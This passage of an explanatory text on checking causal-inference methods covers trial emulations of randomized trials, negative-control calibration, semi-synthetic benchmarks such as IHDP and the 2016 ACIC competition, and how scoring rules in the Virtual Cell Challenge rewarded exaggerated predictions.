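| Statistical significance (full or partial) | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Standardized difference | 75% | 88% | 69% |
| Correlation between trial and emulation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

Even two equally precise studies of exactly the same effect would pass the estimate test only about 83% of the time and the standardized difference test 95% of the time. The closely emulated trials did well by that standard, unlike the rest.

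The correlations deserve less weight. Wang and Schneeweiss found that removing one or two unusual trials could move the overall correlation to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86. Among the closely emulated trials, RECORD1, which tested a drug to prevent blood clots, is an outlier, with a ratio of 0.25 in the trial and 0.17 in the claims. The published estimates for the other 15 trials give a correlation of just under 0.7, compared with 0.93 when RECORD1 is included.

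### A division made after the results

The division into close and less close emulations is the most useful finding if it holds, because it would tell researchers in advance which emulations to trust. To count as close, an emulation needed a reasonable comparator and a reasonable measure of the outcome. It also had to avoid four problems:

- treatment began in hospital, where claims do not record drugs
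- the trial admitted mainly people who had already responded well to one of the treatments
- participants had to stop their usual medication when they entered the trial
- the drug took a long time to work

Wang and Schneeweiss drew up these criteria after seeing which emulations had failed, and they call the analysis exploratory. All four problems could plausibly cause disagreement, but people who know which pairs failed will tend to notice what those pairs have in common, even if it is a coincidence. On its own, the rule about stopping medication excludes from the close group three of the four pairs with the largest standardized differences. The figures in the table therefore show that the criteria fit these 32 trials, but the criteria still need to be tested on other trials.

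The 2026 review by Wang, Tang and colleagues provides part of that test. It covers 106 pairs of trials and emulations from 49 studies, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs that met the criteria for close emulation. So the closeness of the emulation still seems to matter, although the reviewers could see the results when they judged it.

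The individual criteria predicted agreement less well. An earlier analysis by Heyard and colleagues, *Design differences explain variation in results*, had attributed much of the disagreement within RCT-DUPLICATE to treatment started in hospital, stopped medication and delayed effects. In the 2026 review, delayed effects again predicted disagreement, but stopped medication did not, though only 10 of the 106 pairs had that problem. The review's best combination of features explained about a tenth of the variation in agreement. A researcher can use the criteria to spot some emulations that are likely to fail, but meeting them by no means guarantees agreement.

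### When both studies can be right

IMPACT, a trial in people with the lung disease COPD, compared an inhaler containing three drugs with one containing two. Patients on the three-drug inhaler had fewer flare-ups, with a hazard ratio of 0.85. In the emulation, patients on the three-drug inhaler had more flare-ups, with a hazard ratio of 1.13. Among the 32 trials, this was the only case where the trial and its emulation found statistically significant effects in opposite directions.

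The trial's participants were already taking inhalers, which they had to stop when they were randomly assigned to a new one. Anyone who went from three drugs to two lost a drug, and stopping treatment can cause flare-ups for a while. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the participants arrive on three drugs, and that the third drug does nothing for people who have never taken it. On the three-drug inhaler, 30% of patients have a flare-up. On the two-drug inhaler, 30% of those who have never taken the third drug have one, as do 40% of those who have just lost it. The trial finds 30% against 35%, a ratio of 0.86. Among patients in ordinary care who are just starting treatment, the ratio is exactly 1. Both ratios are correct, but only the trial's includes the harm of withdrawing a drug.

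Withdrawal probably explains only part of the real gap. It could make a useless drug look helpful in the trial, but it could not raise the emulation's ratio above 1. Some confounding probably remained, because doctors may give three drugs to sicker patients, and matching had already reduced the ratio from 1.22 to 1.13.

In HORIZON-PFT, an osteoporosis trial, the ratio was 0.59, compared with 0.72 in the emulation. The drug's benefit took time to appear, and patients in ordinary care tend to stop treatment sooner than trial participants. The trial therefore mostly measured the drug's effect when people keep taking it, while the emulation mostly measured its effect as people actually use it. A doctor might want to know either effect, so a forecaster has to say which one they are predicting.

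### Predicting a trial before it reports

For 30 of the 32 trials, the team already knew the result when they wrote the protocol. Registration stopped them from changing the design after seeing the claims results, but knowing the trial's result could still have influenced their choice of a placebo substitute or a length of follow-up. Deng, Polley and colleagues (2022), in *Emulating the GRADE trial using real world data*, give this as a reason to complete an emulation before the trial's results are published. An advance forecast is stronger evidence because nobody can steer it, even unconsciously, towards a result they don't know. If researchers also register it publicly, they cannot quietly drop it when it fails.

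The RCT-DUPLICATE team set out to forecast seven ongoing trials, two of which had finished by 2023. The first was CAROLINA, which compared the effects of two diabetes drugs, linagliptin and glimepiride, on heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Mass General Brigham's registered study, *Prediction of Findings From the Ongoing CAROLINA Trial Using Healthcare Database Analyses*, used data from 48,262 patients. Before looking at the main outcome, the team checked that the data showed, as expected, fewer cases of dangerously low blood sugar on linagliptin and no difference in kidney failure.

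The forecast was a hazard ratio of 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.05), meaning that linagliptin was no worse for the heart. The trial found 0.98 (interval 0.84 to 1.14). Aetion, which supplied the software for the analysis, reports in *Predicting the CAROLINA trial with real-world evidence* (2019) that the team presented the forecast at a conference on a Friday and the trial's results followed on the Monday. By then, HCPLive's *Linagliptin Non-inferior to Glimepiride on Cardiovascular Safety* had already reported the company's announcement that linagliptin was no worse, with the full results still to come.

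The forecast passed all three agreement tests, but they were not hard to pass. A guess that the drugs were equally safe, a ratio of 1, would have been closer to the trial's 0.98 than the forecast was. Matching also barely changed the estimate, since the unadjusted claims gave 0.92, so CAROLINA provides little evidence about whether the method can remove serious confounding.

Matching mattered more in the second trial, PRONOUNCE, which compared the cardiovascular risks of two prostate cancer drugs. Matching moved the estimate from 1.70 to 1.35, and the trial's result was 1.28. But the trial's interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so even the unadjusted figure would have passed the estimate test. The two forecasts show that the procedure can be carried out honestly in advance. Showing that it beats a simple guess would take more forecasts, including some of trials with large effects.

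Researchers may match a trial's result more closely when they already know it. Wang, Tang and colleagues cite a study by Hemkens and colleagues of 16 comparisons in which research on routine health records was published before the corresponding trial. That research greatly overestimated the drugs' effects on mortality. Nearly all the emulations in the 2026 review came after their trials, and they showed no such overall bias. Better design could also explain the difference, since the earlier studies did not set out to emulate a trial and some may have made timing errors like those in the dialysis example. Well-designed emulations that predict trial results in advance could separate the two explanations, but there are still very few.

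### Many questions with a known answer

*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) points out that the decisive check in RCT-DUPLICATE was comparison with the actual trial, and that there is no trial in the cases where people most need an emulation. Negative controls, which pair a treatment with an outcome it cannot affect, can partly replace the trial as a check. They are the medical counterpart of the placebo test on the job-training data.

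A single control outcome is a weak test of whether an emulation is accurate. The RCT-DUPLICATE team checked 35 control outcomes, some of which should have shown no effect and others a known harm or benefit. They got the expected result for 83%, but the checks did little to show which emulations were accurate. Five of the six failures came from emulations that agreed well with their trials. The emulation of IMPACT, which was the furthest from its trial's result, passed its check by finding no difference in pneumonia cases between the inhalers.

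The epidemiologist Martijn Schuemie and colleagues use dozens of controls to measure how far off the method's estimates tend to be. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* describes one of their examples, a comparison of the blood thinners dabigatran and warfarin. Neither drug causes ingrown nails, so if a study finds them more often in users of one drug, something other than the drug is responsible. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* took the same approach to a possible side effect of certain antibiotics, a bulge or tear in the body's main artery. It repeated the analysis on 38 drugs that do not cause the condition, including vitamin C and an acne cream.

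Without systematic error, the estimated relative risks for such controls would vary around 1 only by chance. In empirical calibration, Schuemie and colleagues estimate how far the centre of these relative risks is from 1 and how much they vary beyond chance. They then correct the estimate of interest for the shift from 1 and widen its interval to allow for the extra variation.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a study finds that a drug multiplies the risk of stroke by 1.5, with an interval from 1.20 to 1.88. The calculation uses logarithms, so the estimate is 0.405, with a standard error of 0.115. The researchers repeat the analysis on 40 outcomes that the drug cannot affect. The results centre on a relative risk of 1.2 (0.182 as a logarithm), with a standard deviation of 0.15 beyond what chance explains.

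- The corrected estimate is 0.405 − 0.182 = 0.223, a relative risk of 1.25.
- The new standard error is √(0.115² + 0.15²) = 0.189.
- The new 95% interval is 0.223 ± 1.96 × 0.189, or relative risks from 0.86 to 1.81.

The original interval excluded 1, but the calibrated one includes it. Calibration raises the estimated probability that a study of a harmless drug would produce a result this far from 1 from about one in 2,000 to about one in four. Adding patients would shrink the 0.115 but not the 0.15, so even with unlimited patients the interval would run from 0.93 to 1.68.

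Calibration relies on the estimates for the controls having the same kinds of error as the estimate for the main question. If doctors choose between two drugs according to a patient's risk of stroke, their choices will distort the estimate for stroke but perhaps not the one for ingrown nails. If so, the controls would not reveal the error, and the calibrated interval for stroke would be too narrow. Researchers must also be sure that the drugs do not affect the control outcomes. *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource* describes one precaution, which is to check that doctors and patients have not reported the outcome unusually often among people taking the drug.

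Negative controls also cannot show whether the error changes when a drug has a real effect, so Schuemie and colleagues add positive controls, whose true effect is known and not zero. Because researchers rarely know the exact size of a real drug's effect, the team starts with a negative control and adds simulated cases among the people who took the drug until the relative risk reaches a chosen value, such as 2. The simulated cases follow the patients' recorded risk factors, so they cannot reproduce confounding by factors missing from the records.

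## Infant-health data with invented outcomes: semi-synthetic benchmarks

Schuemie and colleagues added simulated cases to their negative controls to create a few questions with known answers. In semi-synthetic benchmarks, researchers go further and invent every outcome for a set of real people, so they can check a method's estimate for each person.

The most widely used of these benchmarks is based on a real trial, the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP). The program gave specialist child care to premature babies with low birth weight, and the trial found that it raised their scores on cognitive tests. In 2011 the statistician Jennifer Hill turned the trial's records into a test with known answers. *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth, Svensson and colleagues, 2021) describes the two steps she took.

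Random assignment had made the treated and untreated children alike, so Hill first made them differ by removing the treated children whose mothers were not white. That left 139 treated and 608 untreated children, 747 in all, with 25 recorded features each. Some of the untreated children no longer had a treated counterpart. Hill then replaced the real test scores with invented ones. In the version that became standard, a child's expected outcomes are

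- without the care: exp((x + A)β)
- with the care: xβ − ω

Here x stands for the child's features, β for the weight each feature gets, and A for a fixed offset. Each weight is 0 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. The number ω is set so that the average effect on the treated children is exactly 4. Drawing new weights produces a new version of the benchmark, and researchers usually run their methods on 100 or 1,000 versions. Unconfoundedness holds by construction, because nothing except the recorded features and chance affects the outcomes.

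### Scoring individual effects

A method receives each child's features, treatment and one outcome, and estimates the effect of the care on each child. The usual score is the PEHE, short for "precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects". Despite the name, it measures error, so lower is better. It is the square root of the average squared error in the individual effects:

PEHE = √[ (1/n) Σ (estimated effect − true effect)² ]

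Take three invented children and three methods.

| | Score without care | Score with care | True effect | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90 | 89 | −1 | 2 | 2 | −5 |
| Ben | 95 | 96 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Cleo | 80 | 86 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 30 |
| Average effect | | | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| PEHE | | | | 2.9 | 1.7 | 14.2 |

Method A predicts the same effect for every child. It gets the average right, but its errors of 3, 1 and −4 give a PEHE of √(26/3), or about 2.9. Method B is right about Ben and Cleo and has the best PEHE, but it recommends the care for Ada, whose score the care lowers, and ranks her ahead of Ben. Method C predicts five times the true effect for every child and has by far the worst PEHE, but it ranks the children correctly and recommends the care for exactly the two who benefit.

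### The 2016 competition

People who propose a new method usually compare it with two or three others, which they know less well, on data they generated themselves. *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (Dorie, Hill and colleagues, 2017) reports on a competition at the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference (ACIC) in which one group made the data and others entered 30 methods. The organizers also wanted to avoid a problem with comparisons like LaLonde's, where nobody can tell whether a method missed a trial's result because a confounder was missing from the data or because the method handled the data badly. They included every confounder in the data, so any error had to come from the method.

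They started from 4,802 records in a study of American pregnancies between 1959 and 1974, and kept 58 features that a researcher might use to study how birth weight affects IQ. They invented both the treatment and the outcomes, and varied

- how far the formulas departed from straight lines
- whether about 35% or 65% of people received the treatment
- whether some untreated people were unlike anyone treated
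- how many features influenced both treatment and outcome
- how much the effect differed between people

They chose 77 combinations of these settings and made 100 datasets for each, 7,700 in total. Half of the entrants submitted programs that ran on all 7,700 without supervision, and the rest analysed 20 datasets by hand.

The best programs were BART, which adds up many small decision trees, and three that combine several models or choose among them. All four let the data determine how the outcome depends on the features and the treatment. Methods that did not do this generally had larger errors. Most programs still estimated the average effect on the treated well, with typical errors of about 0.05 standard deviations or less, compared with a median true effect of 0.68.

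Their intervals were less reliable. A 95% interval should contain the true effect in 95% of datasets, but BART's did so in only about 82%, and nine methods managed less than 75%. One correction brought BART close to 95% but made its intervals about 50% longer. Dorie and colleagues also tried to work out which methods suit which kinds of data, but could conclude little beyond the general advice to model the outcome flexibly.

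In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) later used the datasets to test ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have replaced. They gave it the original instructions and had it write 20 analysis programs. Three failed to run. Eight had errors similar to those of the middling entries from 2016, and none matched the best. Five made extreme errors, and two of these were off by more than 100 billion standard deviations. One of those two had intervals that contained the true effect about 95% of the time, but only because they were tens of billions of standard deviations wide. Errors that large are obvious, but the mildest of the five was off by about 3 standard deviations, which is easier to miss when nobody knows the right answer.

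Entrants can also work out a benchmark's answers if the true effect is the same in all of its datasets. Perrett, Deshpande and Hill (2026), in *More Treatments More Problems*, describe how they designed the 2026 challenge, which has 9,000 datasets from invented randomized trials, each with four treatments and a control group. They point out that if one treatment's effect were always 4, entrants would see their estimates cluster around 4 and could answer 4 every time. IHDP has this weakness, because Hill fixed the average effect on the treated at 4 in every version. For the 2026 challenge, Perrett and colleagues drew new sizes for the nonzero effects in each dataset and, in most settings, new random functions to link features to outcomes.

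### How a formula picks the winner

Whoever writes the formula also decides, often unintentionally, which methods will do well. Curth and colleagues wanted to know whether TARNet, a neural network, was simply better than causal forest, a method built from decision trees that economists and others use in real studies. In an earlier study using IHDP, TARNet had an average PEHE of 0.88, while causal forest had 3.8.

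Much of the gap came from the exponential in Hill's formula. If we ignore the offset A, a child whose weighted features xβ add up to 1 has an expected outcome of e¹ = 2.7 without the care, and a child whose features add up to 4 has one of e⁴ = 54.6. With the care, their expected outcomes differ by only 3, so the effect of the care is about 49 points lower for the second child. A forest predicts by averaging over similar children, so it can't follow such a steep curve at the edge of the data, where there are few children to average. TARNet had a further advantage because it learns patterns that the two outcomes share, and both of Hill's formulas contain xβ.

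Averaging the scores made the gap look larger. The care has nearly the same effect on every child when most of the weights are zero, but its effects vary widely when many are large. Across 100 versions, the standard deviation of the effects ranged from 0.04 to 51.5, so a few extreme versions dominate the average PEHE. Those versions are also the least believable, because the care greatly harms some children in them. In the versions where effects varied little, the forests did better than the neural networks.

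Curth and colleagues then changed one formula by adding the outcome without the care to the outcome with it, which became exp((x + A)β) + xβ − ω. Subtracting one outcome from the other now cancels the exponential, so the effect is xβ − ω, which is linear in x. The children, their features and their treatments stayed the same, but the ranking of the methods almost reversed. Causal forest now had the lowest error throughout, and the neural networks had no clear advantage. Hill did not design either outcome to imitate real infants, so a doctor can't use either ranking to choose a method.

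### The case for invented data

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that formulas favour some methods, but argue that researchers still need synthetic experiments. Only invented data contain both outcomes for the same person, so only they can show whether a counterfactual prediction is true. Invented data also let researchers vary one assumption at a time. Poinsot and colleagues recommend starting with a simple case in which all of a method's assumptions hold, then adding one complication, such as a hidden confounder or a small sample, and measuring how much worse the method performs before adding the next. Real data rarely allow this. Young and Dillon, for instance, could not remove the hidden confounder they suspected in the Windows data to see whether their error disappeared.

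The experiment with the altered IHDP formula is the kind Poinsot and colleagues want, because it changes one thing and shows when and why forests fail. Curth and colleagues also recommend simulations for understanding why methods differ, so the two papers agree more than they first appear to. Both groups object to averaging the scores on a benchmark and treating the winner as the best method for real data. Poinsot and colleagues ask researchers to publish exactly how they generate their data and which situations the results cover.

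They also concede that a simulation contains only the complications its designer thought of. A method can pass every synthetic test and fail on real data because of something nobody simulated. The simulators that researchers use to test planning agents have the same limitation.

### Realistic data and the part nobody sees

To avoid arbitrary handmade formulas, researchers can use a computer to learn the formulas from real data. *RealCause* (Neal, Huang and Raghupathi, 2020) trains a neural network on a real dataset to predict who receives the treatment and what outcome follows. It keeps the real people's features and uses the network to generate a new treatment and both outcomes for each person. Three settings let users reduce the overlap between the groups, make the effects more uniform, or rescale the outcomes to change the size of the average effect.

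Neal and colleagues check realism with statistical tests that look for differences between the real and generated data. Most of their datasets passed every test. One of those was IHDP, where the true effects are known, so they could also check the generated effects, which is normally impossible. The average effect in the generated data was 4.19, close to the true 4.02, but the individual effects were far off, with a PEHE of 51.5.

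Neal and colleagues blame the small training sample of 374 children. The sample was also too small for the tests to detect much. A plain linear model passed all the tests they ran on it, although Hill's formula contains an exponential. The good average was partly luck. When Poinsot and colleagues reran RealCause on 100 versions of IHDP, the error in the average effect averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45 in one version. The ranking of the tested methods also changed from run to run. RealCause may also favour methods that resemble it, since its network has the same basic design as TARNet.

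Larger samples would reduce these errors, but they would not reveal a hidden confounder. Consider the 1,000 mild cases in the hospital example from the first section, of whom 80% recovered with the drug and 60% without it. Here are two worlds that produce exactly these records:

- In the first, doctors chose among the mild cases at random, and the drug raises recovery by 20 points.
- In the second, the drug does nothing. Robust patients always recover and frail ones never do, but nobody recorded frailty. Of the patients who got the drug, 80% were robust, compared with 60% of the rest.

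A generator that reproduced the records perfectly would pass every realism test in both worlds. But a method that compares treated mild cases with untreated ones would be exactly right in the first world and wrong by 20 points in the second.

RealCause always assumes the first kind of world. Credence, a similar tool introduced in *Validating Causal Inference Methods* (Parikh, Varjao and colleagues, 2022), lets the user choose. The user writes one function for the treatment effect and another for the bias from hidden confounders, and a generative model produces data that fit both functions and resemble the real sample. *Marginal Causal Flows for Validation and Inference* (2024) points out another limitation of RealCause, which is that it can't realistically imitate a treatment whose average effect is zero. RealCause changes the average effect by multiplying all the outcomes by the same number,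 so an average effect of zero would require every outcome to be zero.

Because the user supplies the effect and the hidden bias, Credence can't be used to discover either of them. *Validating Causal Inference Methods* presents it as a way to rank methods under stated assumptions, not to infer the true effect. A researcher can use it to learn which method would perform best if, say, frailty had influenced the doctors, but not to learn whether it did.

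Predictions about individuals have the same problem even without hidden confounding, as the first section showed with the share of patients harmed by a drug. Poinsot and colleagues tested a counterfactual method, CausalNF, on two structural causal models that produce the same observed data but different counterfactuals. CausalNF consistently learned one of the two, so it made large errors when the other had generated the data.

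### Does the PEHE winner win on other measures?

A company deciding which customers should get a discount can't calculate PEHE, so it uses measures that need only recorded outcomes. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) investigates whether the methods that do best on PEHE also do well on those measures. It covers 117 benchmark instances, of which 112 are semi-synthetic: 100 versions of IHDP, 10 datasets from the 2016 competition, one about twins and one based on data from the advertising company Criteo. The other five are real datasets from advertising, e-mail marketing, retail and health.

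Panagopoulos compared 19 methods. Fifteen of them combine one of five recipes with one of three kinds of model: linear models, boosted decision trees or neural networks. The simplest recipe, the S-learner, fits one model with the treatment as an ordinary feature. The T-learner fits separate models to treated and untreated people and subtracts their predictions. The X-, R- and DR-learners add steps that use the propensity score. The other four methods are causal forest, TARNet and the related methods CFR and DragonNet.

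Three of the measures require both potential outcomes: PEHE, policy value (the average outcome if everyone with a positive predicted effect gets the treatment), and the error in the estimated average effect. DragonNet had the best PEHE on average, and the X-learner with boosted trees did best on the other two. The table shows how these two methods ranked, on average across the semi-synthetic datasets, on five measures that need only recorded outcomes.

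| Measure | What it uses | DragonNet | X-learner, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift@20 | Outcomes of treated minus untreated people, among the 20% with the highest predicted effects | 13 | 8.3 |
| Qini | Gain over choosing people at random, for every possible cut-off | 12.3 | 6.7 |
| RATE | Similar to Qini, with more weight on the people ranked highest | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| Factual loss | Error in predicting the outcomes that occurred | 4.7 | 3.5 |
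| ΔATE | Gap between the predicted average effect and an estimate from the test data | 7 | 8.3 |

The method with the best PEHE placed worse than tenth of 19 on all three measures of how well a method ranks people, so a method picked at random would have done better on average. Panagopoulos concludes that researchers should not judge progress by PEHE and semi-synthetic data alone.

The conclusion is sensible, but these rankings are weak evidence for it because the five measures can also be wrong. The first three compare the raw outcomes of treated and untreated people. This works in a randomized trial, but in IHDP and the 2016 data, the designers deliberately made the two groups differ, so the comparison is confounded. ΔATE seems to have a similar problem. On the 2016 data, causal forest ranked first on ΔATE but had the largest error of all 19 methods in estimating the true average effect.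 The X-learner with boosted trees had the smallest error but ranked sixteenth on ΔATE.

DragonNet's scores on IHDP are also inconsistent. It had by far the lowest PEHE, 0.65, but its policy value was 10.4, almost 7 points below the best method, while the other methods scored between 15.9 and 17.1. These scores can't both be right for the same children, because the average loss from bad recommendations can't exceed the PEHE. If a method wrongly recommends against a treatment that would have gained a child 2 points, its estimate of the effect must be off by at least 2. DragonNet's scores may come from different versions of IHDP. Without DragonNet, the X-learner with boosted trees has the lowest average PEHE, and it beats a random pick on all five measures.

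Some disagreement would remain even with perfect data, because the measures assess different things. In the example of the three children, Method C has the worst PEHE but is the best for deciding who should get the care. A company with a fixed number of discounts needs to rank customers correctly by how much a discount would affect them. A doctor weighing a benefit against a side effect needs an accurate estimate of how large the benefit is.

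Panagopoulos also found that rankings on semi-synthetic data did not carry over to real data. None of the three methods that did best on the measures that need both outcomes was among the best on the real datasets. But rankings also differed between the real datasets, and four of them had four different winners on Uplift@20. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from changing datasets, whether real or semi-synthetic.

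The Criteo data allow a cleaner comparison, because the real and semi-synthetic versions have the same people and treatments and differ only in their outcomes. Panagopoulos ran six methods once on each version. On the invented outcomes, the S-learner with a linear model came last on Uplift@20, with about a quarter of the best score. On the real outcomes it came second, about 1% below the best score.

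## The Virtual Cell Challenge: predicting the effects of switching off genes

Cell biologists seldom have to invent outcomes, because they can try an intervention on thousands of nearly identical cells and see what happens. But they never see both potential outcomes for the same cell. To find out which genes are active, they break the cell open and count its RNA, the working copies it makes of its genes. This destroys the cell, so they can't measure it, switch off one of its genes and measure it again. Instead, they compare treated cells with untreated ones.

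A virtual cell is a computer model meant to predict the results of such experiments. Since 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has run a yearly competition for these models, the Virtual Cell Challenge. The institute's scientists switch off genes in the laboratory and keep some of the results secret, so that the models can't simply repeat them. They then score contestants' predictions against the secret results. Every prediction can be checked against a real result, although that result describes a group of cells rather than a single cell.

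### Three scores for one experiment

The organizers of the 2025 challenge measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. They used CRISPRi, a technique that sharply lowers the activity of a chosen gene, to silence 300 genes, each in about 1,000 cells. Which cell receives which treatment is largely random, so comparing the groups is much like comparing the groups in a randomized trial. Contestants could train their models on the results for 150 genes and test them on a public leaderboard that used another 50. The final ranking was based on the remaining 100 genes. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions, and over 300 of them made a final submission.

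For each silenced gene, a model had to predict the activity of about 18,000 genes. Here is an invented example with two measured genes and three silenced ones, P, Q and R. A model predicts that silencing P raises gene 1 by 1 and lowers gene 2 by 1. The last column is for a second prediction, in which both changes are ten times as large.

| Silenced gene | True change in gene 1 | True change in gene 2 | Distance from (1, −1) | Distance from (10, −10) |
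|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +4 | −4 | 6 | 12 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| R | −3 | +3 | 8 | 26 |

The mean absolute error is the average gap between the predicted and true values. The first prediction is 3 too low for gene 1 and 3 too high for gene 2, so its error is 3.

The perturbation discrimination score measures whether predictions for different interventions can be told apart. Each distance in the table is the sum of the gaps for the two genes. The prediction for P should be closest to the true effect of P, but it is closest to that of Q. P comes second out of three, which gives a score of 0.5. First place would give 1 and last place 0, and random guesses average about 0.5.

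The differential expression score compares two lists: the genes whose activity changed by a statistically significant amount and the genes the model predicted would change. If silencing gene P changes four genes, and the model lists three genes, two of them correct, the score is 2/4. If the model lists more than four, only the four with the largest predicted changes count.

Lapierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, describes how the organizers combined the three scores. They compared each score with that of a simple baseline, which always predicts the average effect of all the silenced genes in the training data. A model got 1 for a perfect score, 0 for any score equal to or worse than the baseline's, and a number in between for an improvement on the baseline. Its overall result was the average of these three numbers.

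### Why exaggeration paid

Almost every model did worse than the baseline on absolute error. Silencing one gene usually leaves most others nearly unchanged, so predicting little change tends to keep absolute error low. Suppose there is a 30% chance that silencing a gene raises another's expression by 4, and otherwise nothing happens. Predicting no change gives an average error of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, while predicting 4 gives 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. A forecaster who wants a low error should therefore predict no change, even though the possible increase may be what a biologist wants to know about.

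Most teams already scored 0 on absolute error, so larger errors couldn't lower that score but could raise their discrimination score. In the example, multiplying the prediction by ten raises its absolute error from 3 to 6, but it also makes P the closest match, so the discrimination score rises from 0.5 to 1. Multiplying by 100 instead gives distances of 192 to P, 200 to Q and 206 to R. P is still 8 closer than Q and 14 closer than R, the same margins as when multiplying by ten.

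The margins stop changing because of how the distance works. Call the predicted change in gene j p_j and the true change after silencing some gene k t_kj, and multiply every prediction by a number c. When c is large enough for every predicted change to exceed the true ones, the distance is

c Σ|p_j| − Σ sign(p_j) t_kj

The first sum is the same whichever silenced gene the prediction is compared with, so it can't affect the ranking. The second adds up the true changes, counting those in the predicted direction as positive and the others as negative. It is 8 for P, 0 for Q and −6 for R. Exaggeration therefore makes the score depend almost entirely on the direction of the predicted changes, rather than on both their size and direction. Without exaggeration, a cautious prediction stays close to zero, so it resembles the effects of silencing any gene that changes little, such as Q.

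In *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in real data. They used the measured effects of silencing 115 genes in leukaemia cells, unchanged, as predictions for the challenge's stem cells. The discrimination score was barely above 0.5 with the challenge's distance and nearly 0.8 with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two sets of changes. The leukaemia experiment therefore seemed almost useless for predicting what happens in stem cells under the first measure, but quite informative under the second.

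Liu and colleagues, who came third in the challenge, used the training data to choose how much to enlarge their predictions. They don't regard this as hacking the score, because enlarging a prediction can't correct its direction. They also argue that the size of an effect is a poor target, because it depends on how well the silencing worked and how researchers process the raw counts. This is a fair defence of scoring direction, but it doesn't make the submitted numbers believable descriptions of a cell. The winning model's absolute error was more than 37 times the baseline's, and according to Lapierre that was the lowest error in the top ten. If scores could have gone below zero, all of the top 50 would have had negative overall scores.

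The differential expression score had other weaknesses. Chu reports in *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* that some genes, mostly those that are very active in untreated cells, changed significantly in about 100 of the 150 training experiments. Contestants submitted their own data for untreated cells along with their predictions, so Chu set gene activity in the untreated cells close to zero and predicted the same average profile for every silenced gene. This made the activity of the most active genes appear to rise sharply. The method scored 0.32 on the training data without using any information about which gene had been silenced.

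That is not far below the score of a real experiment. Lapierre split the cells for each silenced gene into two halves, scored one half as a prediction of the other, and got only 0.39. Many genes are almost inactive, and the statistical test can count such a gene as changed because of one or two stray RNA molecules. When silencing a gene had little real effect, most of the "correct" list was noise that no model could have predicted.

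### A prize based on seven measures

The organizers thought it unfair to change the scoring during the competition, so they added a Generalist Prize of $100,000, the same amount as the first prize. They took the 50 final entries with the best challenge scores and ranked them on seven measures: the original three and four others, including the correlation between predicted and measured changes. Altos Labs, a company that studies ageing, won with the best average rank.

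A team that inflates its predictions to do well on one measure will usually do worse on another, so a broader set of measures is harder to game. But only entries that had done well under the old scoring could compete for the prize. An average rank also shows only how the entries compare with each other, and all of them could still be worse than the baseline on absolute error. New measures can also have flaws. *How did we get a regression model to the top*, by Turbine, another competitor, reports that one of the four additional measures scored predictions made from averages over cells too highly.

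Simple methods did well on both rankings. Lapierre's model came 38th in the challenge, tenth on the seven measures and first on one of the correlations. It used published experiments on other cells to find genes that had similar effects when silenced. If silencing genes A and B had similar effects in those cells, and the training data contained the result for A, the model predicted a similar result for B. It outperformed all the deep learning models that Lapierre had spent most of the competition on.

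### Are the models bad, or the measures?

A few months earlier, *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) had tested seven deep learning models. Five were foundation models, which learn from data on millions of cells before researchers adapt them to a particular task. The first test used data from an experiment that had raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. The baseline added the two single effects, so if A raises a gene's activity by 1 and B raises it by 0.5, it predicts that the pair will raise it by 1.5. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline.

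The additive baseline can't predict when two genes together will have an unexpected effect. A model that captured how cells work should have an advantage here, but none of the models found these cases better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells. A second test used single genes absent from the training data. None of the deep models that could make predictions for them consistently beat a baseline that predicts the average effect of the training genes. The most accurate method was a linear model that used data from silencing experiments in another cell line. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall result with several measures of error, but they used only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

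In *Systema* (2025), Viñas Torné and colleagues also found that simple averages did about as well as established models, on ten datasets. They attributed this partly to measuring each effect against untreated cells. Treated cells often share a general reaction, such as stress, whichever gene is silenced, so a model can score well by predicting only that reaction. They proposed measuring each effect against the average treated cell instead, which removes the shared reaction from the score.

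Others put more of the blame on the measures. Palla's *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* describes a proposal by Mejia and colleagues to give more weight to the genes that an intervention changes most. Suppose an intervention changes 20 of 1,000 genes, each by 2. One model predicts no change. Another predicts the 20 changes perfectly but is off by 0.3 on each of the other 980 genes. The average squared error is 0.080 for the first model and 0.088 for the second, so the first scores better. If only the 20 genes count, the error is 4 for the first model and 0 for the second.

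Bisht and Agarwal (2026), in *The Metric Picks the Winner*, show how much the weights can matter. They trained models on the effects of 14,026 chemical compounds on one line of human cells and tested them on compounds with unfamiliar structures. A linear model had the lowest error when genes that vary little counted most. With weights of the kind Mejia and colleagues propose, a deep network had the lowest error, and the same linear model came last among the models that used any information about the compounds' chemistry. The ranking depended on the measure, as it did with the infant-health data, but here every outcome was real. The choice of model made only a modest difference, since even the deep network's error was about 8% lower than that of predicting the average response.

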